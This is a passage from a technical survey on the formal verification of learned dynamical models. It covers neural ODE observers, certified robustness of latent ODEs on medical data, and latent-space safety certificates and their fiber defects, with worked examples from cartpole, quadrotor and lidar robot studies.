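Miao and Gatsis (2023), in *Learning Robust State Observers using Neural ODEs*, train the speed of the observer along with the map from ξ to x. Their training data must include the true states, which limits the method to simulations or systems that can temporarily be fitted with extra sensors. After training, the observer needs only the readings.

The proven error bound for a KKL observer with the exact map has one term that shrinks exponentially and another for measurement noise and disturbances. For two state variables and one sensor, multiplying all the eigenvalues of the observer matrix Λ by k makes the first term decay k times as fast, but it multiplies the noise part of the bound by k² and the disturbance part by k. The bound also contains a constant that limits how much the map from the observer state ξ to the system state x stretches distances.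 If the dynamics are unknown, this constant is unknown too, and the error of the learned map must be added to the bound.

Miao and Gatsis compared fixed and learned eigenvalues in simulations of the Van der Pol oscillator. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated state.

| Observer | No noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise between −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: −5, −6, −7 | 0.055 | 0.116 | 0.321 |
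| Slow: −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.256 |
| Learned from noisy readings | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| Learned with a penalty on fast eigenvalues | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.146 |

The slow observer took about 10 seconds to converge. Learning from noisy readings slightly reduced accuracy when there was no noise but greatly improved it when there was.

The observers were unreliable outside the region covered by the training data. On another oscillator, an observer trained on starting states between −1 and 1 in both variables had large errors when the motion started at (2, 0), while one trained on starting states between −3 and 3 followed the motion well. Miao and Gatsis describe a theoretical guarantee for new states as an open problem. Until one exists, an average test error cannot serve as d in the growth bound, because the bound requires a limit for every starting state under consideration.

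### Verifying the chain from record to prediction

Once the network weights are fixed, software can bound the whole model's output over a set of possible inputs. If sensor errors of up to 0.05 shift the recognition network's mean by at most 0.01, the growth bound limits the change in the decoded reading after 5 time units to 2.97. A reachability tool can often give a smaller limit by tracking the set of latent states the model can reach instead of relying on one Lipschitz constant.

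The 2022 tool NNVODE, from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, computes sets guaranteed to contain the outputs of networks that chain ordinary layers and neural ODEs, working through one part at a time. It can therefore propagate a box of starting latent states through a latent ODE and a decoder. It does not support the recurrent recognition networks of Chen and Rubanova, and the paper lists latent ODEs as future work.

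The experiments included digit classifiers, a cruise-control system and models of small dynamical systems. For a damped oscillator, the fastest method took 34 seconds with no extra latent dimensions and 441 seconds with two, while three more precise methods exceeded the two-hour limit. Randomly generated chains with two neural ODEs of two to five dimensions took between 3 seconds and 20 minutes. Linear neural ODEs were much faster. For the cruise-control system, a linear model took 0.9 seconds and a nonlinear one took 999 seconds.

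Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, verified complete latent ODEs, including the recognition network, on PhysioNet data. Their framework, GAINS, also accounts for the numerical solver. An adaptive solver chooses its step size based on the input, so a range of inputs leads to infinitely many sequences of steps. GAINS allows the step size only to double, halve or stay the same. It merges sequences that reach the same time point with the same step size, then calculates bounds for all the remaining sequences.

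The models had 20 latent coordinates and predicted a patient's last recorded measurements. Most quantities were in units of their standard deviation in the training data. A record counted as certified if changing every input reading by up to ε could not raise the mean absolute error above 1.1 times its original value plus 0.01. The table shows the results for predictions at least 24 hours ahead.

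| Training | Mean absolute error | Certified, ε = 0.05 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With bounds for changes up to 0.1 | 0.515 | 96.2% | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| With bounds for changes up to 0.2 | 0.537 | 99.1% | 89.4% | 50.5% |

The zero certification rates for ordinary training partly reflect loose bounds. At ε = 0.05, a direct search found no harmful changes for 70% of the records, but GAINS could not certify any of them. At ε = 0.1, the search found harmful changes for 76%, so many of these predictions were sensitive to small changes. Training with the bounds made the models much easier to certify, with little loss of accuracy.

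If no sensor error exceeds ε, the calculated output set contains the prediction that the model would have made from perfect readings. It may not contain the patient's actual future measurements, because the calculation does not include errors in the latent dynamics or the decoder. Zeqiri and colleagues also start the latent ODE from the mean of the recognition network's distribution instead of sampling from it, so the result does not cover the rest of that distribution. GAINS bounds the numerical solver's output, while NNVODE bounds the exact solution of the neural ODE, so combining a GAINS result with the growth bound also requires a bound on the solver's error.

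Longer predictions and more latent dimensions make verification harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that for a class of neural ODEs with only five dimensions, it is NP-complete to decide exactly whether a trajectory computed in discrete steps enters a given region within a given number of steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer this question in every case. GAINS avoids this difficulty by computing sets of possible states that may be too large. Its running time therefore grows only slightly faster than the square of the prediction time, but some of its results are inconclusive.

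To turn such an output set into a guarantee about future readings, an engineer would have to add e as a disturbance to the latent ODE and widen the decoded set by c + n. The starting set would also have to contain z₀*, not just the means that the recognition network could return. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) adds error margins to the latent regions of a different kind of model, covered in a later section. For a latent ODE, e is hard to estimate because it concerns the rate of change of z*, and no sensor measures z*.

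## A latent certificate that misses an unsafe physical state

Even a latent model with no error at all can lead to a false safety claim. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct an example with two state variables. In its simplest form it is

x₁′ = u

x₂′ = kx₂,

where k is positive. The encoder keeps only the first variable, so z = x₁, and the system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. (From here on h measures safety and no longer denotes the sensor map.)

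The latent model z′ = u is exact, so its residual is always zero. The obvious way to judge safety from the latent state is to compute 1 − z. Suppose u = 0, x₁ = 0, k = 0.5 and x₂ starts at 0.1. Then z stays at 0, so 1 − z stays at 1, well away from zero. Meanwhile, x₂ = 0.1·exp(0.5t) passes 1 at about t = 4.6, making the system unsafe.

If x₂ starts at 0 instead, the system stays safe forever, but the latent states and inputs are exactly the same. Any function of the latent history, including a check on the model's residual, therefore returns the same value in both cases. For instance, *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that becomes more conservative as the gap between predicted and encoded latent states, which it calls the latent prediction error, grows. Such a filter can detect a bad latent model, but the gap is zero in this example.

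A controller with access to x₂ could keep the system safe by setting u = −kx₂, which holds h constant. The failure comes from the encoder, which discards x₂.

### When no certificate exists

Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function φ of the latent state that never exceeds h at any reachable true state, so the system is safe whenever φ(z) is at least zero. All true states on a fiber share one latent state, so φ has one value for the whole fiber, which can't exceed h at any reachable state there. In the example, the fiber over z = 0 is the line x₁ = 0. Since x₂ grows without limit along this line, h has no lower bound there and no certificate exists.

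Three conditions combine to cause this:

- x₂ never affects the latent state.
- x₂ grows by itself.
- h falls without limit as x₂ grows.

If x₂ decays instead, with x₂′ = −0.5x₂ and a starting value between −0.1 and 0.1, then φ(z) = 0.9 − z is a certificate. If x₂ grows but h = 1 − x₁ − tanh(x₂), then φ(z) = −z is a certificate. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a controller can guarantee safety by keeping x₁ at or below zero, without knowing x₂. Losing x₂ also does no harm if h depends only on x₁.

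Ordinary training can produce an encoder that discards growing variables. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. A second loss term spreads out the latent states so that the encoder cannot map everything to one point. The paper proves that for some linear systems, an encoder that drops every unstable direction minimizes both losses, because the remaining stable directions are easy to predict and can still be spread out.

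To fix this, they train another network to reconstruct the inputs from the first and last latent states of a short window. If the reconstruction is exact, the encoder must have kept every direction that the inputs can influence within that window. This would not help in the opening example, where no input affects x₂.

### Forward and backward conjugacy error

The standard measure of error for a latent model comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Let E be the encoder and J(x) the matrix of its partial derivatives. The controller acts on the latent state alone, and f and g denote the true and latent dynamics with this controller in place. The forward conjugacy error is the largest value, over all true states x in a region, of

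‖J(x)f(x) − g(E(x))‖.

The first term is the velocity of the encoded true state and the second is the velocity that the latent model predicts. The backward conjugacy error compares the two in physical space:

‖f(x) − J(x)⁺g(E(x))‖.

Here J(x)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns a latent velocity into the smallest physical velocity that would produce it. In discrete time, the forward error is the difference between E(f(x)) and g(E(x)), and the backward error is the difference between f(x) and a true state that the encoder maps to g(E(x)).

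In the opening example, the forward error is zero. The backward error is k|x₂| because the pseudoinverse assigns no velocity to x₂. It reaches 0.5 when the system becomes unsafe. The backward error can therefore reveal this hidden motion, but calculating it requires the true state. It also cannot detect hidden variables that stay constant. If k = 0 and x₂ stays at 2, both errors are zero even though the system is unsafe from the start.

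### Transferring a barrier function

A barrier function φ is a function of the latent state that obeys

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

under the latent model, for some positive rate α. The closer φ comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. On the real system, the latent state's velocity differs from the model's by up to γ, the forward conjugacy error. If L is a Lipschitz constant of φ, this changes the rate of φ by at most Lγ, so

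dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so a trajectory that starts above this level stays above it. Lγ/α is the margin lost to model error. Lutkus and colleagues prove the same result for the backward error, where L is a Lipschitz constant of φ(E(x)).

This statement is about the latent state. To conclude that the physical system is safe, Lutkus and colleagues also require that no unsafe true state maps to a latent state with φ ≥ −Lγ/α. The opening example violates this condition everywhere because each fiber contains unsafe states, so their theorem does not apply to it.

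One test of the barrier result used two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. One followed a straight line at constant speed, and the other could move in any direction. A hand-chosen encoder reduced six state variables to three: the relative position of the vehicles and the heading of the controlled one. The latent model left out a disturbance of up to 1 in the controlled vehicle's velocity, so γ = 1. The barrier function was the distance between the vehicles minus 5. With L = 1 and α = 2, it could fall to −0.5 at worst, which is a distance of 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, but they stayed at least 4.5 units apart and the controlled one reached its goal. Dropping the other variables hides no unsafe state here because all physical states with the same latent state have the same distance between the vehicles.

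A Lyapunov function V transfers in a similar way. V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. Under the latent model, each step shrinks V to at most ρ times its previous value, with ρ below 1. On the real system, each step can also add up to Lγ, where L is now a Lipschitz constant of V, so V falls towards a level of at most Lγ/(1 − ρ) instead of zero.

Lutkus and colleagues applied this to a simulated cartpole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. They trained networks to compress its four state variables into two latent coordinates. With L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, they obtained a level of 3.13. When they computed the effect of the model error on V directly, instead of bounding it by Lγ, the level fell to 1.93. The largest starting region they could use was V ≤ 6.71, so the guarantee covers a rather narrow range. They estimated all these numbers from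 sampled states and present them as an illustration, not a rigorous proof.

The encoder maps a surface of true states to the latent target, and V is zero everywhere on that surface, so a small V also does not mean that the cartpole is near its target. The cartpole converged to the true target in the simulations, but this does not follow from the theorem.

The conjugacy error can be too large for a proof even when the controller works well. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate, with 16 state variables and eight latent coordinates. The largest conjugacy error in 547 validation steps near the gate was 2.46. An error of this size could weaken their three barrier conditions by 2.69, 1.64 and 0.76, but the controller satisfied those conditions with margins of only 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09. The quadrotor passed through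 the gate in all five test scenarios, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no certified transfer yet.

Their controller evaluated each barrier at the worst state within the estimation error. When it used only the estimated state, the quadrotor succeeded in only one scenario. This worst-case evaluation covers uncertainty about the state but not the information that the encoder discards. Better sensors reduce estimation error, but the size of a fiber, the set of physical states that share a latent state, depends on the encoder.

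A related method, from *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026), does not need a learned encoder. It transfers a barrier from a simple model to a more detailed one, using a margin that grows with the current mismatch between the two models' states.

### The fiber defect

Lutkus and colleagues rule out a latent state if even one unsafe true state maps to it. Mootz and colleagues instead measure how much safety can vary within a fiber, the set of true states that map to the same latent state. They choose a reference state x* on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the most that true safety h can fall below h(x*), which is the largest value of h(x*) − h(x) over all reachable states x on that fiber. Let D be the largest defect of any reachable fiber.

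The barrier must also be calibrated, which means that φ(z) may not exceed h(x*). Then

h(x) ≥ h(x*) − D ≥ φ(z) − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The first step uses the definition of D, the second uses the calibration, and the third uses the transfer result for barriers. The last expression is a lower bound on true safety.

Suppose that L = 1, γ = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.2. Model error then lowers the bound on h by 0.1 and the fiber defect lowers it by 0.2, so h could fall to −0.3. Since a negative h means that the system is unsafe, this bound alone doesn't guarantee safety. The designer has to add a margin of 0.3 by making the controller enforce the barrier φ − 0.3 instead of φ. Model error can push this shifted barrier down to −0.1, so φ stays at or above 0.2 if it starts there. Since the fiber defect is 0.2, h then stays at or above zero.

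The shifted function must also satisfy the barrier condition, which is harder. Where φ = 0.3, the original condition allows φ to fall at a rate of 0.15, while the new one does not allow it to fall at all. The designer must check that the available inputs can keep φ from falling there. A more accurate latent model would reduce the 0.1 but leave D unchanged.

### Hidden variables that fade

Mootz and colleagues prove that D is finite if the hidden variables contract, meaning differences between them shrink at rate a or faster. If these variables start within V₀ of zero and everything else drives them at a rate of at most κ, they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero.

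An example is the drug system with b = 0, where blood tests give no information about the organ concentration X₂, which obeys X₂′ = cX₁ − dX₂. Suppose that other experiments have established c = 1 and d = 2, that the blood concentration X₁ never exceeds 1, and that X₂ starts between 0 and 1. The formula limits X₂ to 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so it cannot reach the dangerous level of 5. The proof needs no measurement of X₂ during treatment, but it relies on values of c and d that blood tests cannot supply.

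A hidden variable that decays can still make the system unsafe if it decays slowly. Mootz and colleagues illustrate this with x₂′ = x₁ − ax₂ and h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, holding x₁ at 0.5. The latent barrier 1 − z is then 0.5 for every value of a, but x₂ approaches 0.5/a. If a is below 0.5, h eventually becomes negative. With a = 0.8 and x₂ starting no higher than 0.8, the fiber defect is 0.4 and h never falls below 0.1. The defect grows without limit as a approaches zero.

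For linear systems, x′ = Ax + Bu with latent state z = Cx, a theorem gives the exact condition. Take two true states whose difference q never shows up in the latent state. The controller gives both states the same inputs, so the inputs cancel and q′ = Aq under any controller. Some of these hidden differences decay and others grow. Mootz and colleagues call a safety function of the form h = constant + w·x safety-detectable if w·q = 0 for every growing hidden difference q, which means that no such difference changes the value of h.

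If h is safety-detectable, D is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers with the floor −(Lγ/α + D). If h is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists. The proof of the second part starts from one trajectory and constructs two more by adding and subtracting a small hidden difference that grows. All three have the same latent states, so a function φ(z) takes the same values on each. It would have to stay below h on all three, but h falls without limit on at least one of them.

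The theorem assumes that the set of starting states and the observable part of the state are both bounded. It excludes hidden variables that neither grow nor decay on their own, because a constant push can drive them arbitrarily far. The second part of the theorem also requires the starting set to contain a small ball around some state from which the system does not keep getting safer forever.

Ordinary detectability is stronger because it requires all hidden differences to decay. With h = 1 − x₁, the opening system is safety-detectable but not detectable. Control theorists call the more general property functional detectability, and *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) defines it for any linear function of the state. Which version an engineer needs depends on the task. Toso and colleagues prove that if a linear system can be stabilized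 using its full readings and inputs, a controller using only latent states can stabilize it exactly when ordinary detectability holds.

An engineer can check safety-detectability with a short matrix calculation before training any controller. But the calculation uses the whole matrix A, including the part that governs the hidden variables, and the engineer cannot learn that part from latent data.

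### Sixty learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues also simulated a cartpole on a track that ends 2 metres to either side of the centre, with h = 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity allows an exact latent model, because without friction the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed. Two runs began with the same pole state, but one cart was at rest in the centre and the other was 1.5 metres away, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states and residuals were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

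The team then trained 60 encoders that compress the four state variables into two latent coordinates. All learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. Half were also trained so that the cart's position could be recovered from the latent state with a linear formula, which Mootz and colleagues call a safety readout. The barriers used α = 4.

| | Plain training | With safety readout |
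|---|---|---|
| Error in the cart position read from z | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Conjugacy error γ, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Model-error margin Lγ/α, mean | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as useful here if the barrier h is large enough somewhere to cover both margins. Since h never exceeds 1, a defect of 0.8 leaves almost no room for them. The encoders with a safety readout had a larger conjugacy error γ on average, so an engineer who selected encoders by γ alone might well have picked the wrong ones.

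The table compares what one could prove about the controllers, not how well they worked, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. The exception used a plain encoder and is not in the table. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track, where h = 0, but the barrier was still at 0.26 and so did not flag the state as unsafe.

The contrast of 0 to 29 depends partly on how Mootz and colleagues calculated the bounds. They lowered each barrier until it did not exceed h at any visited state, then also subtracted the fiber defect, so they counted some of the variation in h twice. The contrast also depends on α. With α = 1, the model-error margin is four times as large, and only 3 of the 30 encoders with a safety readout had a useful bound. The plain encoders had none at any α tested.

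To estimate D, Mootz and colleagues looked for the largest drop in h between visited states with nearly the same latent state, separately searched along each fiber for lower values of h, and used the larger of the two results. Both searches can miss parts of a fiber or include states that the system never reaches, so they recommend the estimate for comparing encoders, not for certifying them.

### A faint trace of the hidden variable

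Between fully visible and fully hidden lies the case where x₂ has a small effect on x₁:

x₁′ = u + cx₂.

The gain c makes x₂ observable, since x₂ = (x₁′ − u)/c. However, this formula divides any error in the estimated derivative by c. If the derivative is off by 0.01, x₂ is off by 0.01 when c = 1 but by 1 when c = 0.01. When x₁ = 0, an error of 1 equals the distance from x₂ = 0 to the unsafe region.

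A smaller c makes cx₂ change more slowly, so an estimator can compare readings that are further apart. Suppose readings of x₁ are accurate to within n = 0.001 and x₂ changes at a rate of at most 0.5. Once the known effect of u is subtracted, the derivative of x₁ changes at a rate of at most M = 0.5c. The worst-case error in an estimated velocity is at least 2√(nM), and dividing this by c gives a worst-case error in x₂ of at least 0.045 for c = 1 and 0.45 for c = 0.01. The error therefore grows by only a factor of ten when c falls by a factor of a hundred, while the best spacing between readings increases from 0.09 to 0.9 time units.

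If c is small enough, the warning comes too late even when k is known exactly. Let u = 0 and k = 0.5, with x₁ starting at 0 and x₂ at 0.1. As x₂ grows, x₁ moves by (c/k)(x₂ − 0.1). With measurement errors of up to 0.001, the readings can match those of a safe system with x₂ = 0 until x₁ has moved by 0.002. For c = 0.001, this happens at x₂ = 1.1, when the system is already unsafe. The latent model z′ = u, which ignores x₂, still appears very accurate, with an error of only 0.001 when x₂ reaches 1.

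Mootz and colleagues leave open how quickly such reconstructions deteriorate for learned encoders in general.

### Estimating the margins without the true state

Lutkus and colleagues give their encoders the true state, as do Mootz and colleagues in their cartpole experiments. A robot with a camera encodes the camera's readings instead, and the two margins then pose very different problems.

Encoded readings can provide evidence about γ. In discrete time, the engineer encodes two successive readings, applies the latent model to the first and compares the result with the second. The difference r contains sensor noise, as in the scalar system. Suppose that the sensor error is at most n, the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor K, and M is a Lipschitz constant of the latent model. Without process noise, the conjugacy error at the true state behind the first reading is then at most

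|r| + Kn(1 + M).

Extending this bound to states between the readings again requires an assumption about how fast the error can vary.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead use conformal prediction, with latent states computed from several successive camera images. They calibrate a bound on the latent prediction error for each step of a plan, so that the latent state stays inside a computed tube for the whole plan with a chosen probability. A probability of 90% over 20 steps requires 99.5% at each step, which takes at least 199 calibration transitions. Conformal bounds require the transitions in use to resemble those in calibration, so they calibrate on varied runs and keep plans inside the region that the data cover.

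In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. It succeeded in 94% of trials with the tubes and in 31% without them. A classifier trained on labelled images is used to classify latent states as safe or unsafe. The tube guarantee applies only to latent states, and the classifier assigns the same label to every true state on a fiber.

Latent data alone cannot bound D, because a safe and an unsafe run may produce identical latent histories. An engineer can measure h during testing with an additional instrument, such as a laser that tracks the cart, and then look for moments with nearly the same latent state but different values of h. If the instrument is accurate to within 0.05, each difference is accurate to within 0.1. The largest difference found may still be smaller than the true variation, because tests do not visit every state on a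 fiber. Physical knowledge can give an upper bound, as the values of c and d do for the drug system.

Often the only record of safety is a label for whether each action ended safely. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that if this label serves as h, the defect jumps to 1 as soon as one fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it cannot distinguish a slightly flawed encoder from a useless one. They instead count how many safe actions are indistinguishable from unsafe ones at a chosen resolution (explained in "A cooking robot that cannot see temperature or contents"). Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, estimate how much information the encoded readings contain about the label. Neither measure can be used to predict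 whether the missing quantity will fade or grow.

A second encoder trained to predict safety can recover the missing information if the readings contain it. Otherwise, the robot needs another sensor, or there must be a physical reason why the hidden quantity stays within limits.

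## A 26-dimensional robot verified in two latent dimensions

A proof in latent space can avoid the false claim in Mootz and colleagues' example if it treats a latent state as unsafe whenever any unsafe physical state maps to it, and accounts for every motion that the discarded information allows. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) construct such a proof for a simulated robot with a 26-dimensional state in *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*. The first version dates from December 2025, and later versions are titled *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*.

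The system is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ), where f is unknown and includes the controller. The task is to find starting states from which the system reaches a goal region without entering unsafe regions or leaving a domain X. The data are pairs (x, f(x)) with exact readings of the full state.

### Why the next latent state is a set

Reed and colleagues illustrate the effect of compression with the system

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂

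x₂⁺ = 0.1x₁ − x₂,

where ⁺ marks the value one step later. The encoder keeps only the sum, z = x₁ + x₂, so z⁺ = 1.1x₁. Suppose both variables lie between −1 and 1. When z = 1, x₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so z⁺ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.1. When z = 0, z⁺ can be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.1, and any model that predicts a single value has a conjugacy error of at least 1.1 there.

The latent motion therefore follows inclusion dynamics, z⁺ ∈ g(z). The set g(z) contains the encoded next state of every physical state that encodes to z.

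The inclusion contains every true motion but also some impossible ones, because it does not record which physical state the system came from. In the example, x₁⁺ equals z, so after two steps the latent state is exactly 1.1 times its original value. Starting from z = 0, the real system is back at 0 after two steps. The inclusion allows a first step to 0.55 and then a second to anywhere between −0.495 and 1.1.

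### Mapping the unsafe and goal regions

The encoder E is an input convex neural network, so each of its outputs is a convex function of the state. Strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices are meant to keep every fiber, and therefore every set g(z), in one piece. If a set has separate pieces, the method also covers the gaps between them, so the result remains valid but is looser.

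To map an unsafe region, the software encodes random samples from it, takes their convex hull and widens the hull by a margin. In the example, suppose the unsafe region is the corner where x₁ and x₂ are both at most −0.5. It maps to the latent interval from −2 to −1, and the whole interval counts as unsafe, even though the safe state (−1, 0) also maps to −1. In the example of Mootz and colleagues, if X extends far enough in the hidden direction, every latent state is the encoding of some unsafe physical state, so the method would mark the whole latent domain as unsafe and prove nothing.

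Goal regions need the opposite treatment, because a latent state may count as a goal only if no state outside the goal maps to it. If the goal is the corner where both variables are at least 0.5, its latent image runs from 1 to 2, but the state (1, 0.49) lies outside the goal and maps to 1.49. Only latent states above 1.5 can count as goals. The software finds them by encoding the goal, dividing the rest of X into convex pieces, and removing each piece's widened image from the encoded goal.

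If the goal is in the middle of X, no value of z under this encoder corresponds only to goal states, because every line x₁ + x₂ = z that crosses the goal also contains states outside it. A nonlinear encoder can avoid this problem. With z = x₁² + x₂², for example, every state with z below 0.04 lies in the square where x₁ and x₂ are both within 0.2 of zero.

Reed and colleagues state that their encoder always maps convex sets to convex sets, so the hull of the encoded samples lies inside the region's true image. This can fail when the encoder has two outputs. For example, x₁ and x₁² + 0.01x₂ are both convex functions, but together they map a square to a thin curved band whose hull is mostly empty. Some networks that follow all the paper's design rules do the same. The widened hull still covers the band, so the error does not hide unsafe states. However, percentages of latent area are harder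 to interpret because part of the area may correspond to no physical state.

The margin is a more serious problem. An appendix gives a formula for it when samples are spread uniformly over a region inside a unit ball, but in high dimensions the formula's values are far too small. For example, if the region is the whole 26-dimensional unit ball and the encoder keeps only the first two coordinates, the true image is a disc of radius 1. For 10,000 samples and 99.99% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.001. The margin would have to be about 0.28, because most of the ball's volume projects close to the centre of the disc and the outermost encoded sample typically lies only about 0.72 from it. Software that bounds a network's outputs directly would avoid the sampling, but Reed and colleagues consider it less efficient.

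One version of the paper also states that every physical state that the encoder maps into the latent domain lies in X. This does not follow either, because (3, −3) has the same sum as (0, 0). The proof therefore needs a separate argument that the system cannot leave X.

### Regression with an unobserved coordinate

Gaussian-process regression predicts a function's value at a new input as a weighted sum of the training outputs. The weights come from a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. The method also returns a spread σ, which is close to zero near training inputs and grows away from them. For noise-free data, the prediction error is at most

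σB,

where B bounds the norm of the true function in the function space that belongs to the kernel. Functions that vary in ways the kernel does not expect have a large norm. The bound follows from a theorem in Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, which also offers a slightly tighter form.

Ordinary regression cannot learn a set-valued g, so Reed and colleagues add a coordinate c that marks where on the fiber the physical state lies. The next latent state is then an ordinary function G(z, c). In the example with z = 1, c can equal x₁, so that G(1, c) = 1.1c with c between 0 and 1. This coordinate is unobserved only in that the latent state does not contain it. During training, a network computes c from the full recorded state, together with the features that the kernel compares.

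To bound g(z), the software finds the smallest and largest predictions over all values of c and widens this range by the largest error bound. The result is called an inclusion Gaussian process.

Many choices of c are valid, including the next latent state itself, which gives G(z, c) = c. With that choice, however, every latent state could move anywhere and the proof would fail. Encoder training therefore rewards latent motions that fit into small balls. Other loss terms reward accurate decoding and similar distances before and after encoding, and one stops the encoder from mapping everything to a single point. In tests on the six-variable system described below, training on decoding accuracy alone produced latent domains up to 1,600 units wide, while leaving out other terms often made the latent space collapse.

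### The transition system and the theorem

The software divides the latent domain into a finite number of cells. For each cell, it computes a set that contains all possible next latent states and records a transition to every cell that this set touches. One extra cell represents everything outside the latent domain, and paths that enter it never leave. Standard model-checking software then sorts the cells into those from which every path reaches the goal safely, those from which no path does, and those that remain undecided. Dividing undecided cells further can settle some of them.

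The theorem guarantees that if a cell passes, every physical state the encoder maps into that cell reaches the goal safely. Suppose a physical trajectory from such a state enters an unsafe region before the goal or never reaches the goal. Encoding it step by step gives a path through the cells. Each move on this path is a recorded transition, because the computed sets contain every true successor. The path enters an unsafe cell whenever the trajectory enters an unsafe region, and it enters a goal cell only when the trajectory is in the goal. So the path fails too, and the cell cannot have passed.

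The guarantee therefore applies to physical states, whereas the latent barriers of the previous section need an additional condition on the fibers to provide such a guarantee. Reed and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99.99%, but this accounts only for the random sampling of the regions, not for the possibility that B is too small or that the kernel is unsuitable.

### Three, six and 26 variables

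The first test system has three state variables that rotate and decay towards the origin. All three affect the motion, so compressing them to two discards information. The goal is to bring every variable within 0.2 of zero. The second system adds three nonlinear observations of the same variables, and one variant also includes an obstacle.

The third is a robot that moves among obstacles in a plane. Its simulated lidar measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 24 evenly spaced directions, up to 5 units. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers the robot using these distances and the direction to the goal. The 26 dimensions are the 24 distances and the robot's two position coordinates.

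| System | Latent area verified | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables | 100% | 12 minutes |
| Six variables | 100% | 43 minutes |
| Six variables with an obstacle | 60% | 43 minutes |
| Robot, 26 variables | 48% | 2 hours 21 minutes |

Reed and colleagues report the 48% as a mean of 48.15 ± 3.55% over five trials. The other figures, including all the times, come from a version based on single runs, in which the robot's share was 50%. Most of the time went into computing where each cell can move.

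These are shares of latent area, not of physical starting positions, because the encoder may stretch some regions and shrink others. Cells that fail verification are not necessarily dangerous. In the six-variable system, some trajectories passed through the obstacle's latent image but were safe in physical space. Near one of the robot's obstacles, a safe and an unsafe trajectory started in the same latent cell, so no correct method could have verified that cell.

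The alternative is to work in the original coordinates, as Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) did in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. The latent method builds on their approach, whose weakness is the number of cells it needs. Ten divisions per variable give 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁶ in 26.

For the three-variable system, verification in the original space succeeded for every state when the equations were known. With a learned model, it could not show that the system reaches the goal. One variable changes so slowly that, given the model's uncertainty, a cell could always be its own successor, so the verification could not rule out a path that stays in one cell forever and never reaches the goal. The encoder mixed this variable with a faster one, which removed such loops.

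For the six-variable system, verification on a coarse grid in the original space took 51 minutes and succeeded only for cells already in the goal. It did prove that no state leaves X, a fact missing from the latent proof.

The robot is a less demanding test than its 26 dimensions suggest. While the obstacles stay fixed, its position determines all 24 distances and the direction to the goal. Its next position therefore depends only on its current one, and two latent coordinates can in principle represent the full state. A fairer comparison would be a proof that divides the plane itself into cells. Because the obstacles are fixed, one can also avoid the faulty margin by sampling positions in the plane and computing the distances at each one. The other two systems each have three independent variables, so compressing them to two coordinates discards information.

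In another experiment, the robot had to visit two goals in a room with one obstacle. The team trained the encoder on 10,000 data points and the regression model on 30,000. The controller has no memory, so it cannot keep track of which goal the robot has already visited, and in one simulation the robot spent much of a minute circling in the first goal. The proof in the latent space identified most of the area from which the robot can succeed.

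### What the error bound takes for granted

The bound σB requires G to belong to the kernel's function space, but the robot's G does not. The functions in that space are smooth, whereas the distance measured by a lidar beam jumps when the beam slides past the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they instead verify a set of continuous functions that capture the jumps. The boundaries of the undecided areas match the locations of the jumps, which suggests that the method is conservative there, but the theorem does not cover this case.

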